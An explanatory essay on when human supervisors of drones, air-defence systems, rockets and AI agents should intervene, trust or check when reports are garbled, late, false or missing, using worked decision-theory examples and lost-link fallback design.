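# Supervising autonomous systems on degraded or unreliable information: when to step in and when to trust

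## The supervisor's choice: step in, let it run, or check first

Autopilots, delivery drones, air-defence batteries and AI agents that write software now run for long stretches without a human operating them. A person usually still supervises them and has the authority to stop them, redirect them or take over. This supervisor often cannot see the machine and relies on reports of what it is doing. When those reports are garbled, late, wrong or missing, the supervisor has to decide whether to interrupt a machine that may be working properly or let it continue when it may not be.

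Suppose a supervisor is remotely monitoring a delivery drone that cruises at 30 metres a second. Halfway to the customer, the drone sends a position report that fails its error check, which means some of the data changed in transit. The report places the drone 250 metres east of its route, over a school. The last good report, from twenty seconds earlier, placed it on course. A gust or a navigation fault may have taken the drone off course, or it may be where it should be and only the message is damaged. The supervisor can order it to land, let it fly on, or try to find out more.

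A pilot who can see a drone can check its reports by looking at it, but once it is out of sight, the supervisor has almost nothing except those reports. US rules still require a pilot or observer to keep most commercial drones in sight unless the operator holds an individual waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank CSIS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a framework for routine flights out of sight in August 2025, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the legal deadline for the final version.

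### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) uses the term for everything a person does when overseeing a complex, partly automatic process through a computer. The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed action and send back a summary of how things went. This saves the manager a great deal of effort, but most of what the manager knows then comes from the summary.

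Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps. For the drone they would run as follows:

A drone's supervisor has five tasks: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Planning means choosing the route and deciding what should happen if something goes wrong. Teaching (or instructing) means loading the route and the rules into the drone's computer. Monitoring means following the flight and making small adjustments, while intervening means overriding the computer or giving it new instructions. Learning means going over the flight afterwards to improve the next plan.

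Monitoring and adjusting take moments, returning from intervening to instructing takes longer, and what the supervisor learns reaches the next plan only after a long delay. The damaged position report turns up during monitoring, when the supervisor has the least time to think, but the best time to prepare for it was during planning. Sheridan's cycle is still used for newer systems than the ones he had in mind. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with AI coding agents and rearranged his five steps into seven, including separate stages for waiting and for reviewing what the agent has done.

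Checking first should be treated as a separate choice from stepping in or letting the system run, because it comes between monitoring and intervening. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, in which diagnosing a problem comes before intervening in it. A textbook chapter, *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, similarly states that the operator has to estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs help.

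A supervisor can step in without shutting the system down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends the process, from interventions that allow the machine to resume. In his example of a self-parking car, the driver can pause the car while small children walk past, take the wheel for a while, or change a setting so that the car turns earlier. The drone's supervisor has a similar range of options, from telling it to hover for a few seconds to ordering it to land at once.

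Checking takes time, and its effect depends on what the machine does meanwhile. If the supervisor asks for a fresh position and the drone flies on until the answer comes, the supervisor is in effect trusting it until then. If the drone hovers, the check begins with a mild form of stepping in. The supervisor may also need time to switch tasks. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people in automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take control. A drone supervisor may be faster or slower, but a drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover about 800 metres in 27 seconds.

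### How degraded information misleads

Saghafian and colleagues write that a person overseeing a system needs enough knowledge to understand what it is doing and enough power to change it. Degraded information reduces that knowledge. Losing the connection that carries commands or reports can take away the power as well. Reports degrade in four ways, and each misleads a supervisor differently.

A garbled report has been damaged in transmission. An error check can show that something in the message changed without showing what, so the supervisor cannot tell which parts are still correct. Using the report anyway is risky because if the second decimal place of a latitude is off by one, the drone's position on the map shifts by about 1.1 kilometres, and the wrong position looks as plausible as the true one. The supervisor can sometimes rule out a position by working out how far the drone could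 have flown. If it could have travelled at most 600 metres since its last good report, it cannot now be five kilometres away. The 250 metres in the example passes that test, which makes that case hard.

A delayed report may be correct in every detail but out of date. A position ten seconds old places the drone 300 metres behind where it now is. A supervisor acting on that position may correct a deviation the drone has already corrected, and push it off course in the other direction. The danger is greatest when the message has no time stamp or the screen shows old and new positions the same way.

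When a report is missing, the supervisor can infer little from its absence. A silent drone may have crashed, its transmitter may have failed, a hill may be blocking the signal, or somebody may be jamming the signal with radio noise. People tend to fill the gap, often with the last good report, which becomes less reliable with every second.

False reports are the most deceptive because they can arrive on time and undamaged. An attacker may be spoofing the drone, which means feeding it counterfeit navigation signals, or a sensor may be faulty. In either case, the drone may be acting on the same bad data it reports, so it can fly to the wrong place even when its motors and software work properly. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), a set of slides on how people come to trust automation, lists "Is it working?" and "Is it getting good data?" as separate questions for the supervisor.

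A supervisor knows there is a problem with the information when a report is garbled or missing, but not when it is false and convincing. A rule to be careful when in doubt therefore won't help with such a report, because the supervisor won't doubt it.

### Two defaults and two kinds of error

A supervisor who cannot establish the facts can default to caution or to trust. Under a default of caution, the supervisor steps in, or the system goes to a safe condition, unless there is good evidence that all is well. Under a default of trust, the system carries on unless there is good evidence that something is wrong. The two rules lead to the same actions when reports are clear and correct, and to different actions only when the evidence is too poor to show whether all is well, as happens when information is degraded.

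A supervisor who defaults to caution treats a damaged report as a warning. This produces more false alarms, or warnings when nothing is wrong, and each one leads to a needless intervention. A supervisor who defaults to trust treats the same report as no warning and so misses more real faults.

Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that 1,000 drone flights each produce one unreadable position report, that 20 of the drones are off course, and that the supervisor has no other information. Suppose also that a quick check, when there is time for one, detects 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980.

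| What the supervisor does | Needless interventions | Faults left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in every time | 980 | 0 |
| Lets the drone fly on every time | 0 | 20 |
| Checks, then acts on the result | 49 | 2 |

Checking looks far better than either blunt rule, though the table omits how far 18 stray drones fly before the check is complete. The counts alone also don't show whether 980 needless landings are worse than 20 stray drones. That depends on the losses from a landing and from a stray drone. The intervention threshold, the probability of a fault above which stepping in has the lower expected loss, is set by comparing those losses on a single scale.

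A supervisor can't avoid the trade-off by always being careful, either. Herrmann points out that people who trust a system less than it deserves waste effort on needless control and make the people and machine perform worse together, while people who trust it too much endanger equipment and lives. His example of the less serious error is a factory system that predicts when pumps will fail. Such systems often give false alarms when they are new, and a plant that acted on every alarm would pay for many unnecessary repairs. Acting on a false alarm can be more serious with a drone, because bringing it down over a road may hurt someone.

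### What caution means depends on the safe state

The cautious rule is to put a system in its safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm if nobody controls it. This is usually simple for a robot on the ground. *Hector UI* (2025) describes an interface for rescue and inspection robots that lets the supervisor pause or stop the mission at any time. A robot that halts on level ground may waste minutes or block a corridor, but it stays where it is while the supervisor works out what has happened.

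An aircraft in the air has no such option. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their own propellers minutes apart at a test range in Oregon and fell from 217 and 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, faulty readings from lidar (a sensor that measures height by bouncing light off the ground) had indicated that the drones had already landed. Stopping the motors is safe once a drone is on the ground, but doing so at 217 feet destroys it.

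Accounts differ on why the readings were wrong. Claims Journal reports that, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the agency's final report found no rain in the area that day. The sources agree that the altitude reading was false and the software was new. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause from the record of one of the crashes, which names both factors. The mechanism was not new. The NTSB found that in 2019 strong vibration set off the ground-sensing system of an experimental aircraft with eight lift motors, so the autopilot slowed the rotors and the aircraft lost the thrust that held it up.

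Designers of flying machines therefore have to provide a way to reach a safe state. Amazon's MK30 drone has a procedure called a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING, the drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot when it meets unexpected obstacles, weather or air traffic, or in rare cases when several systems fail. An MK30 made such a landing in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable, with some damage to its propellers and no reported injuries. But the procedure relies on the drone's perception of its surroundings, so it offers less protection when that perception fails. It can also go wrong for other reasons. A February 2025 test of the procedure, with a cart in the delivery area and a second drone overhead, ended in a collision and substantial damage, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025).

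Suppose an air-defence battery's computer labels a radar track as an incoming missile and recommends firing, while jamming has left the radar picture poor. The crew could hold fire out of caution, because the track may be an airliner or a friendly jet, or fire out of caution, because a real missile may kill people within a minute or two. A crew that defaults to doubting the machine will refuse the recommendation. Switching the battery off is also risky, because it leaves whatever the battery defends open to attack.

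"When in doubt, switch it off" is therefore an incomplete rule. It works when off is the least harmful state, the command can still reach the machine, and the danger comes from the machine rather than its surroundings. A warehouse robot with a working radio may meet all three conditions. The drone over the school fails at least the first, and a drone with a lost link may never receive the command. The rule also doesn't cover cases where a false report leaves nobody in doubt.

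### Deciding beforehand and deciding on the day

A standing default settles the choice between caution and trust before a bad report arrives. For example, a drone's operator might set a rule that the drone hovers after two damaged position reports in a row and lands at the nearest clear spot after a third. The rule takes no thinking time during the flight, engineers can test it in advance, and it still works if the link is lost. Without a default, the supervisor has to judge in the moment, using what the screen shows and whatever else they know, such as that two other drones on the same radio mast have just sent damaged reports.

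A supervisor using judgement can take account of facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that people were far better than computers at handling a complex process in unusual circumstances, partly because engineers could not specify the goals in advance. That comparison is forty years old and may no longer hold, but the difficulty of specifying everything in advance affects any standing rule, whether a person or a machine follows it. However, judgement depends on the same poor reports, and people make systematic errors with them. They may follow an automated system despite contrary evidence (automation bias), or respond late to a real warning after a run of false ones (the cry-wolf effect).

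Many organisations mix the two. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, an extreme abnormality triggers the emergency systems electronically, and operators take the follow-up actions and manage lesser failures. Designers can also build a check into the rule. Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that registered contact with the ground, and one of Claims Journal's unnamed sources says the drone's software confirmed a landing only if two of three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no prongs. Amazon denies that prongs would have prevented the crashes and says it has since combined several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

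We therefore need evidence on when a default to caution does less harm than a default to trust. For the drone over the school, we would need to know how often a damaged report comes from a drone that is off course, what a forced landing might do to the people below, and how long the battery allows for a check. We would also need to know whether a supervisor who had already seen forty damaged reports that week, all harmless, would still act on this one.

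## Setting the threshold for stepping in

Whether to respond to the forty-first damaged report depends on the probability of a fault and on two losses. Let p be the probability that the system has a fault, given everything the supervisor knows. Let M be the loss if a faulty system keeps running, and F the loss if the supervisor stops a sound one. M and F can be measured in money, injuries or lost time, as long as both use the same scale.

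Letting the system run costs something only if it is faulty, so the expected loss is p × M. Stepping in costs something only if the system is sound, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Stepping in is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F. Rearranging that gives the intervention threshold:

Step in when p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a stray drone that keeps flying does 100 units of harm and a needless landing does 5. The threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so 1,000 and 50 would give the same threshold. In the invented figures used earlier, 20 drones in 1,000 were off course, so the prior (the probability that a drone is off course before any report arrives) is 2%. That is below 4.8%, so a supervisor who knows nothing else should let the drone fly. Over 1,000 flights, trusting every drone does 2,000 units of harm (20 × 100), while landing every drone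 does 4,900 (980 × 5).

Doctors have the same rule for deciding when to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If B is 100 and H is 5, the threshold is again 4.8%.

Weather forecasters use a similar model, called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to the early twentieth century. A user can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or risk a loss L. The user should protect when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. This differs slightly from the supervisor's formula because the user pays C whether or not the bad weather comes. If a landing costs the drone's operator 5 units even when the drone is faulty, the threshold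 is 5/100, or 5.0%, instead of 4.8%.

Richardson lists some cost-loss ratios from actual trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All are far below one half, so someone in work like this who waits until trouble is more likely than not will act much too late.

### How good an alarm has to be

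Suppose the drone's supervisor now has an alarm as accurate as the earlier quick check, which goes off for 90% of faulty drones and 5% of fault-free ones. In 1,000 flights it goes off 67 times, 18 of them for real faults, so an alarm raises p from 2% to 27%. That is well above the threshold, and the supervisor should step in even though almost three in four of these interventions will be needless. When the alarm stays silent, p drops to 0.2% and the supervisor should let the drone fly on. The two missed faults account for 200 units of loss and the 49 needless landings for 245, a total of 0.445 units per flight, compared with 2.0 for always trusting.

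If faults were ten times rarer, with 2 stray drones in 1,000, the same alarm would raise p only to 3.5%, and the supervisor should ignore it. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes this problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no crash is coming.

An alarm is worth following if its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate exceeds a required ratio, which *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives from the costs and the prior. In the supervisor's terms, the required ratio is F/M multiplied by the prior odds against a fault. For the drone, the required ratio is 0.05 × 49 = 2.45, and the alarm's ratio is 90/5 = 18, so the alarm is well worth following. If faults were ten times rarer, the required ratio would be about 25, and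 the alarm would not be worth following.

The required ratio also determines how sensitive the alarm should be. Signal detection theory covers this problem of sorting overlapping signals into two categories. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that the observer picks a cut-off and treats everything beyond it as a signal. The best cut-off depends on how much the two categories overlap, how common each is, and the gains and losses from right and wrong answers. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the designer usually sets the cut-off in automated systems.

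Suppose that the reported positions of sound drones scatter around the route and those of stray drones around a line 200 metres to the east, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The best cut-off is the position that is 2.45 times as likely to come from a stray drone as from a sound one, which is 145 metres east of the route. A report of 250 metres gives a 29% probability of a fault, so the drone should land. If interference doubles the standard deviation to 200 metres, the best cut-off moves out to 279 metres. A report of 250 metres then gives a 4.1% probability of a fault, so the drone should fly on.

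The best threshold changes again if the person receiving the alarm may start to ignore it. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) use Aesop's fable as an example, where sending six villagers up the hill costs $60 and losing three sheep costs $600. If the villagers always came, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false. But false alarms make the villagers stop coming. If compliance rises with the warning threshold, all forecast probabilities are equally common and protection is cheap, the best threshold in the model rises to about 58%. Raising the threshold helps much less, saving under 5%, when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Experiments would be needed to show how far real supervisors behave like the villagers.

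### What noise does to the best default

Suppose the radio link replaces half of the alarm's reports with coin flips, and the supervisor cannot tell which ones. The alarm then sounds for 70% of faulty drones and 27.5% of healthy ones. When it sounds, the probability p that the drone is faulty is 4.9%, just enough to justify a landing. If the link replaces 60% of the reports, the alarm sounds for 66% of faulty drones and 32% of healthy ones, p falls to 4.0%, and an alarm no longer justifies a landing.

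The table gives the expected loss per flight. The last column shows the same calculation for a drone that can land with little loss, where F is 1 instead of 5.

| Policy | Loss when F = 5 | Loss when F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always let the drone fly | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always stop it | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Follow the clean alarm | 0.445 | 0.249 |
| Follow the alarm with half its reports garbled | 1.95 | 0.87 |
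| Follow the alarm with 60% garbled | 2.25 | 0.99 |

With F at 5, the half-garbled alarm saves only 0.05 units per flight compared with ignoring it. This margin is small enough that using the forecasters' threshold of 5.0% would reverse the decision. Once the link garbles more than about 52% of the reports, the supervisor does better to ignore the alarm and let every drone fly.

When F is 1, the threshold falls to 0.99%. This is below the prior of 2%, so a supervisor without useful information should stop the drone. The clean alarm still helps, because its silence is good enough evidence to let a drone fly. When 60% of the reports are garbled, silence leaves p at about 1.01%, just above the threshold, so stopping every drone has the lowest expected loss.

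The two columns have the same drones, faults and noise. Noise unrelated to the fault moves p back towards the prior, and the prior and the losses then determine which default is better. For this drone, the default should be caution if the loss from a needless landing is below about 2.04 units, and trust if it is above. This reasoning fails if faults cause missing or corrupted reports, because those are then evidence of a fault.

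An alarm is most valuable to a supervisor for whom always stepping in is about as good as never stepping in. Richardson shows that a forecast has its greatest value, relative to a perfect one, for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate of the event. With one set of five-day rain forecasts, users with ratios around 0.3 obtained up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2 gained nothing. A noisy report can therefore help one operator but not another who flies the same drones.

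### Why garbling cannot help a lone supervisor

The losses in the table rise with every increase in noise. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that adding noise can never make things better. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the general result. One source of information is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding random noise to the other's reports. Anyone who updates beliefs correctly will do at least as well with the original as with the garbling, whatever their prior and losses. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the result in terms of expected utility, which stays the same or falls under garbling.

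One direction of the proof is short, because a supervisor with clean reports could always garble them at random and then follow any policy that is possible with the noisy ones. The converse takes more mathematics. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if one source is not a garbling of another, the first does strictly better for some prior and some decision.

For many pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other, and the ranking depends on the losses from misses and false alarms. Suppose a human observer catches 80% of faults with 2% false alarms, while the automatic alarm catches 90% with 5%. If the loss from a false alarm, F, is 5, the expected loss per flight is 0.445 units with the alarm and 0.498 with the observer. If F is 10, it is 0.69 with the alarm and 0.60 with the observer. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding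 to failures*, propose comparing expected values in this way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

The theorem assumes that the supervisor knows how noisy the reports are and adjusts for it. A supervisor who keeps following the 60%-garbled alarm loses 2.25 units per flight, more than a supervisor with no alarm. The theorem also covers only one decision-maker facing a passive source. When two parties have different private information and respond to each other, as with an AI agent that can choose when to defer, giving one of them more information can make the outcome worse.

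A noisy report can also lose all its value while it still carries some information. The 60%-garbled alarm raises p from 2% to 4%, but with F at 5 it cannot change what the supervisor should do. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) cites earlier work on the general conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

If an error check identifies the damaged half of the reports, which are no better than coin flips, the supervisor can follow the clean half and let the drone fly when a report is damaged. The expected loss is then 1.22 units per flight, compared with 1.95 without the check.

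The design of the display matters for a similar reason. An ordinary alarm is silent when all is well, but it may also be silent when it has no information. Inagaki and Ikebe (1988), in *A mathematical analysis of human-machine interface configurations for a safety monitoring system*, compared such an alarm with a display that can also report that the plant is safe, and proved that the second is better at avoiding catastrophic accidents. A default to caution depends on such reports, because without them the supervisor has no good evidence that all is well and would have to stop every time. Wang and Inagaki (1993) extended the analysis to four alarm designs and showed that the right pairing of display and safety policy can minimise needless shutdowns and dangerous failures at the same time, so designers should choose the default and the display together.

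### What a check is worth

A perfect check removes the loss the supervisor would otherwise expect. Its value is therefore the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F, which is largest at the threshold. For the drone with F = 5, its maximum value is 4.76 units. The table also shows the value of an imperfect second check with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, whose errors are independent of the first alarm's.

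| What the supervisor knows | p | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of an imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean alarm is silent | 0.2% | Let it fly | 0.21 | 0 |
| Nothing beyond the prior | 2% | Let it fly | 2.0 | 1.56 |
| Half-garbled alarm sounds | 4.9% | Step in | 4.75 | 4.02 |
| Clean alarm sounds | 27% | Step in | 3.66 | 0.79 |

An imperfect check is worth nothing when no result could change the decision. For the drone, that is true below about 0.3% and above about 32%. If the check costs the operator 1 unit, it is worth ordering only between 1.4% and 25%. Medicine has a matching three-way rule, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* attributes to Pauker and colleagues (1980). The doctor does nothing below a test threshold, treats at once above a treatment threshold, and orders a test in between.

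Delay also adds expected harm, which grows with p. Suppose the drone keeps flying during a perfect check, and a faulty drone would do 20 of its 100 units of harm in that time. After the half-garbled alarm, the delay adds an expected 1.0 unit of harm and the check is worth 4.75, so the supervisor should check. After the clean alarm, the delay adds 5.4 units and the check is worth 3.66, so the supervisor should land the drone first and investigate on the ground.

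### When stepping in prevents only part of the harm

The threshold so far applies only when stepping in prevents all of the harm from a fault. Often it prevents only part of the harm, because it comes too late or the supervisor's control is too weak. Let e be the share of M that stepping in still prevents. By stepping in, the supervisor then gains p × e × M and loses (1 − p) × F, so the threshold becomes F/(F + eM).

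With e at 0.3, the drone's threshold rises from 4.8% to 14%. The clean alarm, at 27%, still justifies a landing, but the half-garbled one is now well below the threshold. With e at 0.1, the threshold is 33%, and even the clean alarm is not enough. As time runs out, a landing needs stronger evidence even though the danger is just as great, because it can prevent less harm to make up for its drawbacks.

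Djulbegovic and colleagues find the same effect with medical treatments, in that the less effective the treatment, the more probable the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. They calculate this minimum probability by dividing the harm of treatment by the product of the treatment's effectiveness and the harm of the disease. With the drone's figures, their formula gives 17% instead of 14%, because a drug's side effects affect patients with the disease as well as those without it.

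An intervention can also do more harm than the fault it responds to, which makes e negative. Cutting a drone's power in mid-air does this when the only fault is a wrong position. No value of p justifies such an intervention, so a plan has to define the safe state before it sets the threshold.

### When nobody knows the probability

All of this requires a value for p, and a new system may have no record from which to estimate it. If 62 comparable flights pass without a fault, an operator can exclude a fault rate above 4.8% with 95% confidence. For the drone with the 1% threshold, excluding a rate above the threshold takes about 300 fault-free flights. A software update or a new jammer in the area can make the old flights irrelevant.

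Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss a person suffers and the smallest loss they could have had in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. The regret is 100 if the supervisor lets a faulty drone fly and 5 if the supervisor lands a sound one. The rule therefore favours landing, as it does whenever M is larger than F.

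This default to caution is based only on the sizes of the losses, so it can do worse than trust. If the true fault rate is 2%, it loses 4.9 units per flight, while trust would lose 2.0. Minimax regret makes better use of partial knowledge. If the supervisor is sure only that p lies between 1% and 8%, trust could be at most 3.4 units worse than the better choice and landing at most 3.95 worse, so the rule selects trust. If p could be as high as 10%, trust could be 5.5 units worse, and the rule selects landing. In this model, applying the rule means comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold.

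A supervisor may also care more about a terrible month than about the average one. Richardson notes that the simple model assumes the user cares only about long-run average expense. Stephenson drops that assumption and examines how to limit extreme total losses over 30 days, for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and has a cost-loss ratio of one tenth. A false alarm rate of 8% minimizes the average loss, while a rate of 23% minimizes the extreme loss. An operator who could survive many needless landings but not two crashes in a month has good reason to step in more often than the basic formula implies.

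Reversible actions reduce the need to know p precisely. Suppose the drone can hover while the supervisor finds out for certain what is wrong, that hovering contains the fault, and that a needless pause loses 0.5 units. The threshold for hovering is then 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%. At the prior of 2%, hovering loses an expected 0.49 units, compared with 2.0 for flying on and 4.9 for landing. Even a supervisor who knew only that p was between 1% and 10% would know to hover. But hovering helps only if better information arrives during the pause. Otherwise, it just postpones the choice and drains the battery.

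Critics of precaution object that it gives no guidance when both choices can be disastrous. The air-defence crew faces such a choice, and could call either firing or holding fire the cautious option. Stepping in means refusing the computer's recommendation to fire, so M is the loss if the crew fires on an airliner and F is the loss if it lets a real missile through. If both are 100, the threshold is 50% and the worst regret is 100 whichever the crew chooses. Treating a disaster as infinitely bad doesn't help. If only M is infinite, the threshold is zero and the crew could never fire while any doubt remained. If both are infinite, the formula gives no threshold.

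The objection is right about that case, but it doesn't defeat precaution in general. The drone's losses differ by a factor of twenty, so a cautious rule has a clear meaning there, and the operator can calculate what following it gives up. For the crew, the losses favor neither choice, so the decision depends almost entirely on p. A perfect check at p = 50% would be worth 50 units, half of a disaster, which justifies spending heavily on a second radar or a direct line to air traffic control. Holding fire for ten seconds to use them is reversible if the missile is a minute away, but if it is eight seconds away, waiting is the same as refusing to fire.

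## Deciding in advance what the system does when contact is lost

Once a drone's radio link drops, the supervisor cannot ask for an updated position or order a landing, and the drone does whatever its operator programmed it to do. The operator has to choose that response before take-off, without knowing where the drone will be when the link fails or why it will fail.

Reports and commands often disappear together because they share a radio, an antenna or a line of sight. A hill between a drone and its ground station blocks both. Jamming drowns out signals at the receivers closest to the jammer, so it can block one without the other. A jammer near the drone stops commands from arriving, while the drone's reports may still reach the ground. If the jammer is near the ground station instead, it blocks the reports, but the drone may still receive an order to land. The supervisor could send that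 order, but without an acknowledgement would not know whether the drone was coming down.

A fixed fallback removes some of this uncertainty. Even with no messages from the drone, the supervisor knows what it will try to do and can clear the landing site or warn air traffic control.

### Detecting a lost link

The drone has to detect on its own that it has lost contact. Designers usually have the ground station send a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. When a heartbeat doesn't arrive, the drone starts a timer, and when the timer runs out it begins its fallback.

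The length of the timer is a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Suppose a flight has 30 brief dropouts whose lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of one second. A 3-second timer would run out about 1.5 times per flight, nearly always needlessly. A 10-second timer would run out needlessly only about once in 730 flights, but a drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover 300 metres in that time with nobody able to stop it.

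Railways face the same choice. On lines where the European Train Control System uses radio to give trains permission to move, each country decides beforehand how a train reacts if it receives no valid message for a set time. The options are an emergency stop, ordinary braking or no reaction, so the same equipment can brake a train in one country and let it continue in another.

### What each fallback needs

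| Fallback | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A place where standing still does little harm | The machine blocks a road or an escape route |
| Hover | Power, and a way to hold position | The battery runs down, or wind carries the drone away |
| Land at once | Clear ground and a sensor that can find it | The drone comes down on people, water or traffic |
| Return to base | Working navigation, enough energy and a clear route | Someone jams the navigation signals, or a headwind uses up the battery |
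| Continue the plan | A plan that still fits the circumstances | Circumstances change and nobody can call the machine back |
| Continue with narrower authority | Limits that the machine can measure for itself | A faulty sensor hides the fact that the machine has crossed a limit |

Many consumer drones return to their take-off point when they lose the control link. This works well when only the radio has failed. But someone who jams the link may also jam satellite navigation, and then the drone can't navigate back. Spoofing is worse, because the drone may fly to the wrong place and land there without detecting the error. A military drone that returns successfully can also lead an enemy to its operator.

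Energy limits how long a drone can wait before it turns back. Suppose a drone loses its link 8 kilometres from base, has 450 seconds of battery left, and uses as much power hovering as flying forward. In still air the return takes 267 seconds, so the drone can hover for up to 183 seconds while it waits for the link. Against a headwind of 10 metres a second, the return takes 400 seconds, which leaves only 50 for hovering. If the operator had set the hover time for still air, the drone would run out of battery before it reached base. Designers therefore tend to arrange fallbacks in a sequence, such as a short hover, then a return, then a landing on the way if the battery gets too low.

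The fallback can also fail to start. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and flew about 23 miles towards Washington, entering restricted airspace before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure. A year earlier, the US Air Force had shot down one of its own Reaper drones to keep it from leaving Afghan airspace after the crew lost control of it. Lost-link software rarely runs in normal service, so faults in it can stay hidden until a real loss of contact unless operators deliberately cut the link in tests.

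Aviation has long relied on continuing the plan for safety, though this may seem the most trusting option. Under US rules, a pilot whose radio fails while flying on instruments in cloud follows the last route that air traffic controllers assigned. If they assigned none, the pilot flies the route they said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan. The pilot flies at the highest of the altitude controllers assigned, the altitude they said to expect and the minimum for that part of the route. A pilot in clear weather should stay in it and land as soon as practicable. Because controllers know these rules, they can keep other aircraft out of the way. An unexpected turn for home might be safer if there were no other aircraft around, but not in busy airspace.

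A drone can use part of this arrangement. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link can set its transponder to code 7400, which alerts controllers. But the airliner's pilot can still look out of the window and abandon the plan if it stops making sense. A drone has nobody aboard to do that, so its plan needs to limit how long or how far it flies.

### Trust with a time limit

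Rocket launches have an explicit limit of this kind. If a rocket veers off course, a safety crew or an onboard computer can destroy it or shut down its engines before it threatens people. But sometimes tracking fails and nobody on the ground can tell whether the rocket is on course.

US launch regulations use the data-loss flight time to set how long a rocket may fly without tracking before the operator has to end the flight. Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines it as the shortest time in which a vehicle, thrusting or gliding, could go from its trajectory to a state where it might break a flight safety limit. Operators set these limits to protect the public, allowing for where debris would fall. The older part 417, which part 450 replaced, used the shortest thrusting time before hazardous debris could reach a protected area.

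A simplified example shows the calculation. Suppose tracking fails when a protected coastline is 13 kilometres to one side of the rocket. At worst, the rocket begins to turn towards the coast at that moment, accelerating sideways at 20 metres per second squared, and debris takes 60 seconds to fall once the crew destroys it. After t seconds of thrust:

- the rocket has moved 10t² metres towards the coast;
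- its sideways speed is 20t metres a second, so the debris drifts another 1,200t metres as it falls.

The two distances add up to 13,000 metres when t is 10, so the data-loss flight time is 10 seconds. An operator who forgot about the falling debris would have allowed 36 seconds. If tracking returns after 7 seconds and shows the rocket is on course, the flight continues. If the destruct command takes 2 seconds to work, the crew has to send it by the eighth second.

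Unlike the intervention threshold, this rule doesn't depend on the probability of a fault. Most rockets that vanish from the tracking screens may be flying normally, and the rule will destroy some of them if tracking stays down. But it avoids many of the needless losses that cautious rules usually cause, because the crew has until the deadline to restore tracking. Even a rocket that has turned the wrong way cannot reach anyone in the first eight seconds.

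The method depends on a stop command that works without the tracking data. Launch operators have traditionally fitted rockets with a separate radio receiver for this command. Others, including SpaceX on its Falcon 9 since 2017, use an onboard system that can end the flight without a signal from the ground. The method also depends on a tolerable safe state. Destroying a rocket is expensive, but the operator has already kept people away from the area where the debris should fall.

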